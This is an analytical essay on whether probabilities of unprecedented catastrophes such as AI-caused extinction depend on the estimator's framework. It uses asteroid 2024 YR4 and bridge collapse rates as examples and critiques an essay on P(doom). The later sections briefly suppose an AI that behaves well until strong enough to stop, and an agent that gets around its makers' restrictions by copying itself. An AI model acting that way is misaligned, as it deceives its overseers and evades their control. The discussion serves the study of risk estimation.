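# How far the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe depends on the framework used to estimate it

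## What makes a risk well measured, with asteroids and bridges as examples

An unprecedented catastrophe is a disaster of a kind that has never happened, and human extinction is the clearest example. Researchers and forecasters estimate the probabilities of such disasters so that governments and others can compare dangers. These estimates look just like the numbers an insurer uses for car accidents, but their quality varies considerably. Teams of astronomers using different methods get nearly the same chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, while published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction range from far below 1% to well over 50%.

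A spread that wide could mean that some estimators are careless. It could also mean that the available evidence does not settle the number, so each estimate mostly reflects what its author assumed at the start. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from the online discussion of AI risk, argues for the second explanation, and its vocabulary is useful even to readers who reject its argument. It calls a probability "canonical" when it is "stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence". In plainer terms, an estimate is stable if it comes out nearly the same under every reasonable framework, and framework-dependent if it changes greatly from one reasonable framework to another, given the same evidence.

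A framework is the set of assumptions an estimator starts from: the causes considered, the past cases counted as similar (the reference class), and the prior, which is the probability given to a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account. The frequency of the event in the reference class serves as the starting estimate for the new case. An insurer pricing one driver's policy might use all drivers in the same city as the reference class, or only those of the same age with the same type of car. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on how governments should treat such probabilities, suggests that the choice of dataset might change a car-accident estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The essay also concedes that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one, so every estimate depends on its framework to some extent, and the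 useful question is how much.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, estimates its diameter at about 61 metres. An object of that size could wreck a city and its surroundings but poses no danger to humanity as a whole. Its possible collision with the Earth on 22 December 2032 would happen once or not at all, so nobody could estimate the probability by counting how often 2024 YR4 had hit the Earth before.

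Three centres calculated the probability anyway: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, the European Space Agency's (ESA's) coordination centre for near-Earth objects, and an Italian service called NEODyS. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the episode for NASA from interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails. The table combines its chronology with NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

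| Date | NASA's impact probability | The other two centres |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | within 20% of NASA's figure |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.5% | 0.99% (ESA), 0.89% (NEODyS) |
| 28 January | 1.2% | also above 1% |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% (ESA), 2.3% (NEODyS) |
| 19 February | 1.5% | ESA's figure also halved |
| 20 February | 0.28% | – |
| 24–25 February | 0.004% | 0.001% (ESA) |

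The impact probability in each row is calculated from telescope images, each of which gives the asteroid's position on the sky at one moment, with a small error. Many slightly different orbits fit the positions collected so far. Analysts follow these orbits forward to December 2032, and the impact probability is the share that hits the Earth, weighted by how well each orbit fits the data. The orbits that hit and the orbits that miss also put the asteroid in slightly different places next week, so observing it then rules out the orbits that don't match. Astronomers can therefore gather evidence about an impact years before its date, without any impact taking place.

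The same procedure explains why the probability rose before it fell. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions in 2032 stretch along a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it. If all positions are equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. New observations shorten the line to 33 Earth widths, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance is now 3%. A few more nights of observations shorten the line again, the Earth falls outside it, and the chance drops to almost zero. ESA describes this pattern as well understood, and specialists expected it. Borzych records that on 22 January Paul Chodas, the head of NASA's centre, thought the probability might reach 4 or 5% before it fell. Similarly, the probability for the asteroid Apophis reached 2.7% in 2004, before astronomers found it in older archive images and could rule out the impact.

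Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 during a Torino scale*, trace the February collapse in the impact probability to particular observations. A full moon had stopped observations for about a week, and when observers resumed, the asteroid had faded so much that only large telescopes could follow it. The positions they measured in the second half of the month ruled out nearly all the remaining orbits that led to a collision. By 8 March, according to Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*, the centres had formally excluded an impact in 2032.

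That left a small chance of hitting the Moon, which readers can recalculate from the published numbers. Before the observations reported in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026), the asteroid's predicted position in 2032, measured along a line near the Earth, was 269,000 km with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. Orbits that strike the Moon cross that line between 257,870 and 260,500 km. A bell curve with that centre and width puts about 4% of the probability in this range, which matches the published chance of a lunar impact.

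In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed the asteroid on two dates. In the images, it was about 22 pixels from where a Moon-bound asteroid would have appeared. The new prediction was 280,610 km with a standard deviation of 720 km, so the edge of the strip was about 28 standard deviations away. With a margin that large, even the most pessimistic reasonable starting estimate leads to the conclusion that the asteroid will miss the Moon.

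The estimated impact probability rose sixtyfold in seven weeks and then fell to almost nothing, and these large swings came from new evidence. Stability, as defined above, concerns how closely different frameworks agree when given the same evidence, so the fair comparison is between the figures within each row of the table. On 21 January the centres were about a factor of two apart, and at the peak the highest figure exceeded the lowest by about a third. Small gaps can still matter when a rule has a threshold. In December a difference of less than 20% led two centres to place the asteroid at level 1 of the Torino scale, which grades impact hazards from 0 to 10, while NASA left it at 0.

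These gaps probably arose because the teams treated the data differently. They gave less weight to observations that came without error estimates and discarded positions measured against outdated star catalogues. They also rejected a supposed sighting from 2018, because the asteroid would then have been too faint for the telescope used. Competent people could make each of these choices differently. Borzych adds that the centres kept their own methods but checked one another's data, so their results are somewhat less independent than they appear. Japan's space agency, using its own software, reported similar but slightly lower figures.

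Another major reason asteroid risk is well measured is that all the teams use the same theory of gravitation. They can also limit how much the effects it leaves out could change their answer, with a precision few other fields can match. For example, a rotating asteroid radiates heat unevenly, which gives it a tiny push called the Yarkovsky effect. De Wit and colleagues found no sign of that push in the data, but when they allowed for a plausible range of it, the uncertainty of the 2032 prediction grew by 5%.

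### From small impacts to large ones

The probability for a known asteroid is one kind of estimate. How often large asteroids hit the Earth at all, including those nobody has found, is another, and it needs a different method because very large impacts are too rare for anyone to have watched one. Researchers start from small impacts, which are common. *Small Near-Earth Asteroids as a Source of Meteorites* (2015) gives a formula that fits the record for objects around a metre across:

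N = 3.7 × E^(−0.9)

Here N is the number of impacts per year with at least energy E, in kilotons of TNT. At one kiloton the formula gives 3.7 impacts a year. Each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts about eight times rarer. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 released roughly 500 kilotons and injured more than 1,500 people. The formula gives one impact of at least that energy about every 73 years.

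Extending a curve beyond its data is risky because kilometre-sized bodies may not follow the pattern of metre-sized ones. Telescope surveys provide an independent check. Astronomers count the asteroids found near the Earth, correct for those the surveys miss, and multiply by the chance that an object on such an orbit hits us. According to the 2015 review, the resulting estimates generally agree well with the extended curve for asteroids larger than about ten metres.

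Estimates of how often asteroids hit the Earth agree well, but for some sizes they still differ by as much as a factor of four. For objects of roughly ten metres, satellite records of exploding fireballs suggest one impact every ten years, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model of the near-Earth population built on survey data, gives one in about 17 years, and its successor *NEOMOD 3* (2024) gives one in about 40. For objects over 140 metres, *NEOMOD 3* gives an average interval of 19,000 to 24,000 years. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) arrives at one in about 11,000 years by simulating five million objects, of which three hit the Earth. With so few hits, chance could easily have changed the result. Two hits would have given one impact in about 17,000 years, and four hits one in about 8,000. The paper nevertheless finds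 that recent estimates for this size class broadly resemble one from 1958, made when astronomers knew of far fewer such objects. Estimates for objects over a kilometre have changed more. *NEOMOD 3* puts their average interval at 570,000 to 660,000 years.

Competent analysts' estimates here differ by a factor of two to four, which is tolerable for most purposes. For 2024 YR4, the centres' figures differed by at most about a factor of two up to the February peak, and by a factor of four at the end, when both were close to zero. Getting from an impact rate to the risk of a global catastrophe also requires an estimate of how large an impact has to be before dust darkens the sky and agriculture fails. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that researchers derive that threshold from nuclear test data and some assumptions about physics. The final figure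 therefore rests partly on counting and partly on theory, and each can be partly checked against the other.

### Bridges and Bayes' rule

Bridges show the more familiar way of measuring a risk, which is to watch a great many similar things and count failures. They are also a convenient place to introduce the rule that governs how evidence should change a probability. Bayes' rule is simplest when stated in odds:

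posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability an analyst gives one hypothesis divided by the probability they give another, before seeing the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the evidence favours neither hypothesis and the odds stay the same.

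The absence of disasters can be strong evidence about a risk if the competing hypotheses imply different numbers of disasters. Suppose one hypothesis gives each bridge in a large group a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in any year, and another gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance. A single collapse is ten times as probable under the higher rate, so its likelihood ratio is 10. One bridge surviving one year is very weak evidence, because the probability of survival is 0.999 under the higher rate and 0.9999 under the lower. But the ratios for each bridge multiply, so if 10,000 bridges all survive the year, the combined ratio favours the lower rate by about 8,100 to 1. An analyst who began with odds of 100 to 1 on the higher rate would now hold odds of about 81 to 1 against it.

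In practice, analysts spread their belief over all possible rates rather than just two. A standard way to do this is with the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose average is a / (a + b). Starting with this distribution is like having already observed a collapses and b uneventful bridge-years, where a bridge-year is one bridge watched for one year. To update it, analysts add the number of new collapses to a and the number of new uneventful bridge-years to b.

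Two analysts might start with very different priors for a bridge's annual failure rate. The pessimist uses Beta(1, 99), which averages 1 in 100, and the optimist uses Beta(1, 99,999), which averages 1 in 100,000. The United States has somewhat more than 600,000 highway bridges, so one year of observation gives a record of about that many bridge-years. Suppose that record contains 128 collapses. The next table shows how both analysts' estimates change as a record with roughly that collapse rate grows.

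| Bridge-years | Collapses | Pessimist's estimate | Optimist's estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.091% | 0.00099% | 92 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.030% | 0.0027% | 11 |
| 100,000 | 21 | 0.022% | 0.011% | 2 |
| 600,000 | 128 | 0.0215% | 0.0184% | 1.17 |

In the last row, the pessimist has a Beta distribution with 129 collapses in 600,100 bridge-years, and the optimist has one with 129 in 700,000. Their estimates started a thousandfold apart and now differ by 17%. The pessimist's estimate has fallen by a factor of about 47 and the optimist's has risen by a factor of about 18, though neither had to accept the other's starting assumptions. The optimist's figure is still a little low because a prior worth 100,000 bridge-years still has some influence when combined with 600,000 real ones.

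The ratio in the table's last column does not depend on how many bridges fell. Both analysts started with the same first number, 1, so counting the collapses multiplies both estimates by the same factor. Had no bridge collapsed in the 600,000 bridge-years, the estimates would be far lower, at 1 in 600,100 and 1 in 700,000, but their ratio would be the same. The two estimates are close because the record is long, and they would be equally close whether it contained 128 collapses or none.

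### What a good average leaves out

The arithmetic assumes that all the bridges share one failure rate and collapse independently, but old bridges fail at different rates from new ones, and a single flood can destroy several in the same valley. An estimate can be very reliable for the average bridge and still be a poor guide to a particular one.

Engineers cannot wait for a new bridge to build up a record, so they calculate its probability of failure. The strength of the steel and the weight of the traffic both vary, so the margin between them does too. The reliability index measures how many standard deviations the average margin lies above zero, the point at which load equals strength. If the margin follows a bell curve, an index of 3.5 corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.023%, or 1 in 4,300. American bridge design applies the index to a life of 75 years, so the resemblance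 between this figure and the annual rates in the table is a coincidence.

Engineers call the resulting probability notional because it covers ordinary variation in loads and materials but leaves out gross errors, such as a mistake in the drawings or a badly built connection. A bridge can meet its target index and still collapse because of such an error. The index is most useful for comparing designs on a common scale. Someone who reads it as the actual chance of collapse has adopted the designer's framework, including its list of causes, perhaps without noticing.

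The estimated risk of a bridge collapse depends on which causes analysts include. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and the bridge collapsed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2025 that the bridge's risk of collapse from a ship collision had been far above the level that accepted engineering guidance allows. The standard calculation multiplies the number of passing ships by the chance that one goes off course, the chance that a stray ship hits a pier, and the chance that the pier gives way. Because this calculation doesn't require a previous collapse, analysts could have measured the danger reasonably well in advance with ordinary data on ship traffic. An estimate based on the average for all bridges, or on this bridge's strength under normal road traffic, would have missed it.

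Bridge risk is therefore better measured for the population of bridges than for a single bridge. There is enough evidence about the population that even an extreme prior barely changes the estimate. The estimate for a single bridge depends heavily on whether the analyst has considered ship collisions.

### Rare, unprecedented and unsettled

The examples above show that a low probability, an event that has never happened and a probability that evidence cannot determine are three different things, though people often treat them as much the same.

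A probability can be very low and well measured. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the chance of 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth as 1 in 26,000 and named three centres that supported the figure. Analysts could estimate such a small probability because they calculated it from positions and orbits instead of waiting through 26,000 comparable approaches.

An estimate can be useful even when the event has no precedent. Analysts could say a good deal about the risk from asteroids over a kilometre wide, though none has struck in recorded history, and about the risk from 2024 YR4, which had never struck either. Whether an event has a precedent also depends on how it is described. The collapse of a bridge that is still standing would be unprecedented if described as the collapse of that particular bridge, but not if described as the collapse of a bridge, because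 many bridges have collapsed. Choosing a description means choosing a reference class, which is easy for bridges because engineers broadly agree on what makes two bridges alike.

Whether evidence can fix a probability does not depend on how large or small that probability is. Suppose the two bridge analysts assess a single installation of a new kind, starting from the same priors they used for the bridges. After fifty years without an accident, the pessimist puts the annual risk at 1 in 150 and the optimist at 1 in 100,050, still a factor of 667 apart. Both have updated correctly, and nothing in the record shows which of them started with the better prior. Their estimates depend on the framework because fifty years is a short record. More installations, or much more time, would bring their estimates together, just as the bridge data did.

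Waiting for more observations may not resolve some disagreements. Astronomers could separate collision orbits from harmless ones because the two kinds put the asteroid in different positions in February 2025, nearly eight years before any possible impact. But if a dangerous world and a safe one would look alike until the disaster, every earlier observation would have a likelihood ratio near 1. This situation is called screening, and a longer record would then barely reduce the disagreement between the two analysts.

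## The view that evidence short of the catastrophe cannot settle the number

In *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 20 February 2026, E.G. Blee-Goldman argues that screening is the normal condition of AI risk. The essay is about P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Blee-Goldman sets aside the usual objections to such figures: that people forecast badly, that the world is too complicated to model, or that a probability for an unprecedented event has no meaning. The essay instead considers a reasoner with unlimited computing power who makes no logical mistakes and updates perfectly by Bayes' rule. Blee-Goldman argues that if even this reasoner cannot settle the number, human forecasters cannot either.

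Blee-Goldman's running example is a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards misaligned AI as the default path to disaster. Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die of something. Yudkowsky answered with a mocking parable in which AI is an incoming asteroid and those who welcome it for the sake of eternal life reason like a cult. Blee-Goldman treats the two pictures as rival frameworks, but concedes in a footnote that Bostrom asserts no single value of P(doom) and works through values from 1% to 99%. The two men differ mainly over how to decide under risk, so their dispute illustrates a clash of frameworks but does not show two people reaching different probabilities from the same evidence.

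### Frameworks as programming languages

The ideal reasoner in the essay uses Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats the history of the world as a string of zeros and ones, and each hypothesis as a computer program that prints such a string. It formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, by halving a program's prior weight for every extra bit of length. A hypothesis whose shortest program is 5 bits shorter than a rival's therefore starts with 2^5, or 32, times the weight.

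The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows that predictions based on program length therefore depend on the language too. Suppose the history so far consists of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros for ever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter and several more lines. A reasoner who measures simplicity in Python will expect another zero. But someone could design a language with a built-in command for "zeros up to the tenth place, ones after that". Printing endless zeros would take the longer program in that language, so a reasoner who measured simplicity in it would expect a one.

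Neth calls the second kind of language "gruesome", after "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is grue if it is green and somebody has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald seen so far fits both descriptions equally well, but "green" implies that the next one will be green and "grue" implies that it will be blue. People find "green" simpler because their language has a word for it.

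Blee-Goldman applies the same idea to AI. In a framework built around misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers never intended, a route to disaster can have a short description, such as that the system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. If the framework is instead built around institutions that adapt to new technology, a safe outcome can be described just as briefly, while the disaster needs a long description. Switching frameworks therefore reverses whether the safe or the disastrous futures count as simple. Blee-Goldman calls this the complexity inversion, but introduces both claims about description length with "perhaps" and does not measure the lengths.

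Agreeing on a natural language may not end the dispute. One proposal is to allow only languages that a short program can translate on some reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that somebody still has to pick the reference machine.

### How a preference of five bits becomes a gap of 84 points

To see how language affects P(doom), divide the models of the future into a high-risk group, which gives catastrophe a probability pH, and a low-risk group, which gives it pL. If w is the share of belief on the high-risk group, the overall estimate is the weighted average:

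P(doom) = w × pH + (1 − w) × pL

Let the high-risk group start with an advantage of b bits, which means odds of 2^b to 1 in its favour. Evidence against it worth e bits has a likelihood ratio of 2^e and reduces the advantage to b − e. Turning these odds back into a share of belief gives

w = 1 / (1 + 2^−(b − e))

This is the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. An advantage of a few bits pushes w close to 0 or 1, after which further small changes in the advantage make little difference.

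Suppose pH is 0.9 and pL is 0.01. The first estimator's framework favours the high-risk group by 5 bits and the second's favours the low-risk group by 5 bits, so before any evidence w is 32/33 for the first and 1/33 for the second. The table shows how their estimates change as evidence against the high-risk group accumulates.

| Evidence against the high-risk group | Likelihood ratio | First estimate | Second estimate | Gap in points |
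|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 87.3% | 3.7% | 83.6 |
| 1 bit | 2 | 84.8% | 2.4% | 82.4 |
| 5 bits | 32 | 45.5% | 1.1% | 44.4 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 3.7% | 1.0% | 2.7 |

If screening holds, the estimators stay near the top of the table however long they wait. Ten bits of evidence would nearly end their disagreement, and that is not an extraordinary amount. The 10,000 bridges that all survived a year, with their combined ratio of 8,100 to 1, provided about 13 bits.

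The theorem in Blee-Goldman's essay gives a guaranteed minimum for the gap, which is lower than the gap in the table. It assumes only that the evidence is worth at most e bits, and it counts that amount against each estimator's prior separately. With one bit against each, w becomes 16/17 for the first estimator and 1/17 for the second, so the gap is 15/17 of the distance between 0.9 and 0.01, or about 78.5 points. When both estimators agree on the likelihood ratio, one piece of evidence cannot count against both priors, because they lean in opposite directions, and the gap after one bit is the 82.4 points shown above. As the initial preferences grow stronger, the gap approaches the full 89 points between pH and pL.

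Moderate models narrow the gap between the two estimates if both frameworks give them the same weight. If each estimator puts half of all belief on moderate models with a 30% chance of catastrophe and divides the other half as before, the estimates become 58.7% and 16.8%, which halves the gap. Blee-Goldman replies that a change of language would also shift the weight of the moderate models, pulling them towards whichever extreme has become simple. This may be true, but the essay derives no figure for how far they would move.

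A translator program lets one language run programs written in another, so the length of a hypothesis can differ between the two languages by at most the length of the translator. This result, called the invariance theorem, limits the gap between two estimators' odds to the combined length of the translators in the two directions, which would have to be at least 10 bits in the example. Blee-Goldman cites this limit to show that the argument doesn't justify just any number.

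The upper limit on how far the odds can differ is extremely high, though. If the translator in each direction is 100 bits long, about the length of a dozen typed characters, the odds could differ by a factor of 2^200, or roughly 10^60. A high limit doesn't show that two actual frameworks are far apart, because two languages may need a long translator and still agree on which models of AI are simple. The whole gap depends on the assumed initial preferences of 5 bits.

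### What a longer record guarantees

Specialists have known for decades that Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of language, and their usual answer is that data wash the difference out. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the mathematical basis for this. If M_U and M_V are the priors that belong to two universal machines, which play the part of languages here, then there are constants c and C, both above zero, such that for every finite string x

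c × M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C × M_U(x)

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) therefore regards the choice of machine as a problem only when the history is short. Someone can then always find a machine that predicts any continuation they like, but as the history grows, the prediction stops depending on the machine. The treatise suggests putting existing scientific knowledge, in the extreme case all of it, before each new problem so that the history is never short.

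The inequality limits disagreement about a single event less than it appears to. It compares the probabilities that two machines assign to whole strings, whereas a prediction is the probability of the history followed by the event, divided by the probability of the history alone. Two machines' predictions can therefore differ by a factor of up to C/c. If c is 1/32 and C is 32, that factor is 1,024, so one machine could give the event a probability of 0.08% and the other 82%. The machines cannot keep disagreeing this much in the same direction about what actually happens, because the factors would multiply and soon violate the inequality. But the inequality does not determine when the large disagreements occur.

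*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states the guarantee as a count of mistakes. A Solomonoff predictor makes a limited number of wrong predictions on any sequence generated by a deterministic program, and changing the machine alters that number only by a constant. A fixed number of extra mistakes over a lifetime hardly matters to someone who forecasts the weather every day. But if a catastrophe can happen only once, the forecaster has only one prediction to get right, and that prediction may be one of the extra mistakes.

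Long-run agreement also has exceptions. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that for any two predictors of this kind, there are sequences on which they never converge to the same predictions. The convergence theorems allow such sequences because they hold only with probability 1.

Sterkenburg also reconstructs an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always adding the symbol to which it gives a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Forecasters cannot run Solomonoff's method itself, so they would have to use computable approximations, and Neth argues that these do not always converge on one another. Their estimates may therefore always depend on the language they choose.

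For an agent that acts as well as predicts, the guarantees are weaker still. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose its actions. Leike and Hutter know of no invariance theorem for AIXI, and they describe cases in which an unlucky choice of universal Turing machine makes it misbehave drastically. An agent's actions partly determine what it observes, so its observations may not correct a bad prior.

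### A thousand safe years

Blee-Goldman writes that a thousand years of safe AI would never wash out the priors, and presents screening as something the argument proves. However, the essay's mathematical appendix introduces screening as a definition, and the theorem about the gap assumes that screening holds. The appendix doesn't show that AI risk has this property.

Some models of AI risk lack it. In one such model, AI has the same chance of causing a catastrophe every year. If that chance is 1%, the model gives n safe years in a row a probability of 0.99^n, while a model in which AI is harmless gives them a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio in favour of the harmless model is therefore 1 / 0.99^n. The table shows the corresponding ratios for three levels of risk.

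| Yearly risk | 10 safe years | 100 safe years | 1,000 safe years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 38,000 | more than 10^45 |

An estimator who began with odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the 1% model would, after a thousand safe years, hold odds of about 720 to 1 against it, so the claim about a thousand years is false for this model. The essay's practical worry has more merit, because a government that has to decide within ten years would see a ratio of only 1.1 and could do little with it. Any short record has this weakness, however, and more time would remove it.

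This calculation counts humanity's survival as evidence, which some writers dispute. Had a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so survivors always find a past without one. If that made survival worthless as evidence, the likelihood ratio would be 1 for any risk of extinction, and Blee-Goldman would have the missing proof of screening. *Dispelling the anthropic shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues against the claim that unobservable histories bias estimates of catastrophic risk as survivorship bias would. One reason to agree is that a dangerous world is less likely than a harmless one to contain any survivors after a thousand years, so finding some still favours the harmless world.

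Screening does hold exactly for another kind of model, in which danger begins only above a level of capability that no AI system has yet reached. Below that level, this model and the harmless model both give a safe year a probability of 1, so a thousand safe years of weak AI would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The model is like the program that prints ten zeros and then ones, because it differs from the harmless model only in what it predicts for cases that nobody has yet observed.

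Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They call it the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much optimisation would be dangerous, so we would expect a safe history with weaker systems whether it is true or false. The researchers take no position on its truth. They point out that nobody should test it directly, and that even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which would add to the risk if there is one.

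Kovarik and his co-authors ask whether theory could take the place of experiment, and list what a formal model would need before it could help to evaluate one common argument for the hypothesis. Its designers must at least have tried to make it resemble reality. The things people care about, such as humans, must be made of simpler parts, and an agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything. Some outcomes must represent extinction. Finally, the agent needs some way around the restrictions its makers impose, such as copying itself or working through other agents. Each requirement makes the model more complicated and its best strategies harder to work out rigorously. They conclude that the risk might be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not it is real.

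People who believe in a threshold rarely claim to know where it lies, so safe results still provide some evidence against their view. Suppose a high-risk model places the threshold at one of ten levels of capability, all equally likely, and predicts certain disaster once AI reaches it. If AI passes three levels safely, that result had a probability of 0.7 under the model, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a model in which AI is harmless is 1.4. After five levels it is 2, and after nine it is 10. Most of the evidence therefore comes when few levels remain, later than an estimator would want it. Someone who moved the threshold up after every safe level would get no evidence at all, but Bayes' rule doesn't allow a hypothesis to change after the result is in.

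### The aliens and the meteor

A commenter on the essay answered it with a thought experiment in which the inhabitants of an Earth-sized planet that no meteor has ever struck see one the size of the Moon heading for them. They know a great deal of physics and geology. The commenter argued that it would be absurd to tell them that the probability of their extinction is unknowable because nothing similar has happened before.

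The commenter added that AI resembles this case because relevant evidence is abundant. People who argue about AI doom appeal to models of how algorithms, economies and governments work, and their opponents test those models against other facts. An ideal reasoner with enough patience could follow such a dispute to its end. In an extreme case, the reasoner could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence, atom by atom, and count the survivors.

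Blee-Goldman agreed about the meteor. The aliens face an unprecedented event, but they understand its mechanism, and each new observation helps them tell whether the meteor will hit. Blee-Goldman argued that in the case of AI, people disagree about the mechanism. A large amount of data is no use unless the rival models predict different data, and more computing power cannot supply observations that nobody has made. The ideal reasoner does not know the true laws of the universe and can only average over all the computable universes that fit the observations so far.

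This reply concedes more than it seems to, because it makes whether evidence can settle the number depend on whether people share a well-tested account of the mechanism, whereas the essay's title attributes the problem to the lack of a precedent.

Blee-Goldman's defence of screening is also conditional. Blee-Goldman grants that frameworks differ in how accurately they predict some parts of the record, but adds that successful models are modular, so someone who expects doom can adopt a rival's better account of economics and keep the forecast of doom. Once both sides predict the same record, the likelihood ratio is indeed close to 1. But if the forecast followed from the part of the model that failed, its defender must add a separate assumption to keep it. Under Solomonoff's rule, every added bit halves the prior weight, so ten bits of repairs would lower the forecast's odds as much as ten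 bits of contrary evidence. The forecast avoids this penalty only if it never depended on the parts of the model that observers can test.

The imaginary simulation has a further problem: its assumption of unlimited computing power was meant to strengthen the essay's argument, but it strengthens the commenter's instead. The two sides in the dispute about AI accept the same physics, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power who had learned that physics would need no separate prior for doom. It could calculate what happens from the present state of the world, and would be unsure only about chance events and facts it had not observed, such as the contents of particular computers and people's intentions. Universes with other laws could also fit the record, but they should carry very little weight after so much scientific data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* makes this point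 about long histories.

Human forecasters cannot run the simulation, so their high-risk and low-risk models are competing guesses about consequences that nobody can calculate. The models may make nearly the same predictions about everything observed so far. Screening could therefore be roughly true for people even if it fails for the ideal reasoner. How true it is depends on which tests the models predict different results for. Blee-Goldman accepts that such tests could exist, since the essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on observable precursors of catastrophe and what each would mean.

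### Futures that no finite record can classify

The reply to the commenter ended with another question. If the reasoner could foresee the position of every atom in some future year, would that arrangement count as doom? The essay's second main argument is that, under one common definition of doom, no calculation can always answer this question.

That definition is the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which means that there is some time after which humanity never recovers. "There is some time" would cause little trouble by itself, just as an observer can confirm that a program stops at some time by seeing it stop. But "never recovers" covers every later moment without end. However long observers wait, they cannot confirm the loss, because humanity might still recover after a million years of ruin. They also cannot rule it out, because a flourishing civilisation might still collapse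 for good.

To estimate the probability that humanity will collapse permanently, an estimator needs a rule that determines whether any simulated future contains such a collapse. The rule must give its result after checking only a finite stretch of that future. If the result is yes, humanity could still recover after that stretch, and if it is no, humanity could still collapse later and never recover. Every such rule therefore misclassifies some possible future.

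A simple rule will misjudge many futures. A longer rule can make fewer errors, but it will reflect its author's framework. Blee-Goldman calls this the precision-robustness tradeoff. A rule's error is the total Solomonoff weight of the futures it gets wrong. For a rule k bits long, the error is at least about 2^−k times a constant, so halving that minimum takes one more bit. The bits needed to correctly sort the difficult cases encode the digits of an uncomputable number related to Chaitin's constant. No program can generate those digits, and observations of the past do not contain them. The essay concludes that the estimator must choose them.

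The theorem proves that some error is unavoidable, but the minimum it sets is tiny. For a rule of 100 bits, the minimum is 2^−100, which is less than 10^−30. A particular rule's error might be far larger, but showing that it is large enough to change a percentage would take a different argument. The essay also assumes that the future has no end and can contain computations of any complexity. If the future had a last moment, "never recovers" would mean "does not recover before the last moment", and a long enough simulation could check it.

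The argument from misleading continuations doesn't apply to extinction by 2100. A rule can check whether anyone in a simulated history is alive on the last day of that year, and nothing that happens afterwards can change the answer. Extinction with no date is an intermediate case. A simulation can confirm it when the last person dies, provided humans do not reappear, but no finite simulation can show that it will never happen. Setting a date doesn't remove the first problem, since evidence about extinction by 2100 could still be screened.

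Forecasting researchers have run into the definitional problem in practice. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Jhrosenberg recalls that a research team first wanted to stay close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. After interviewing experts, the team struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and even more for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Forecasters need such criteria to know what observation would settle a question.

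Unclear definitions can also make people seem to disagree about risk when they agree. Suppose two people share a model that gives extinction a probability of 10% and a permanent worldwide dictatorship without extinction 15%. If one counts only extinction as doom and the other counts both outcomes, their figures for P(doom) will be 10% and 25%. Blee-Goldman formally divides any gap between estimates into a part that comes from different definitions and a part that comes from different models, which is the only part that evidence about AI can reduce.

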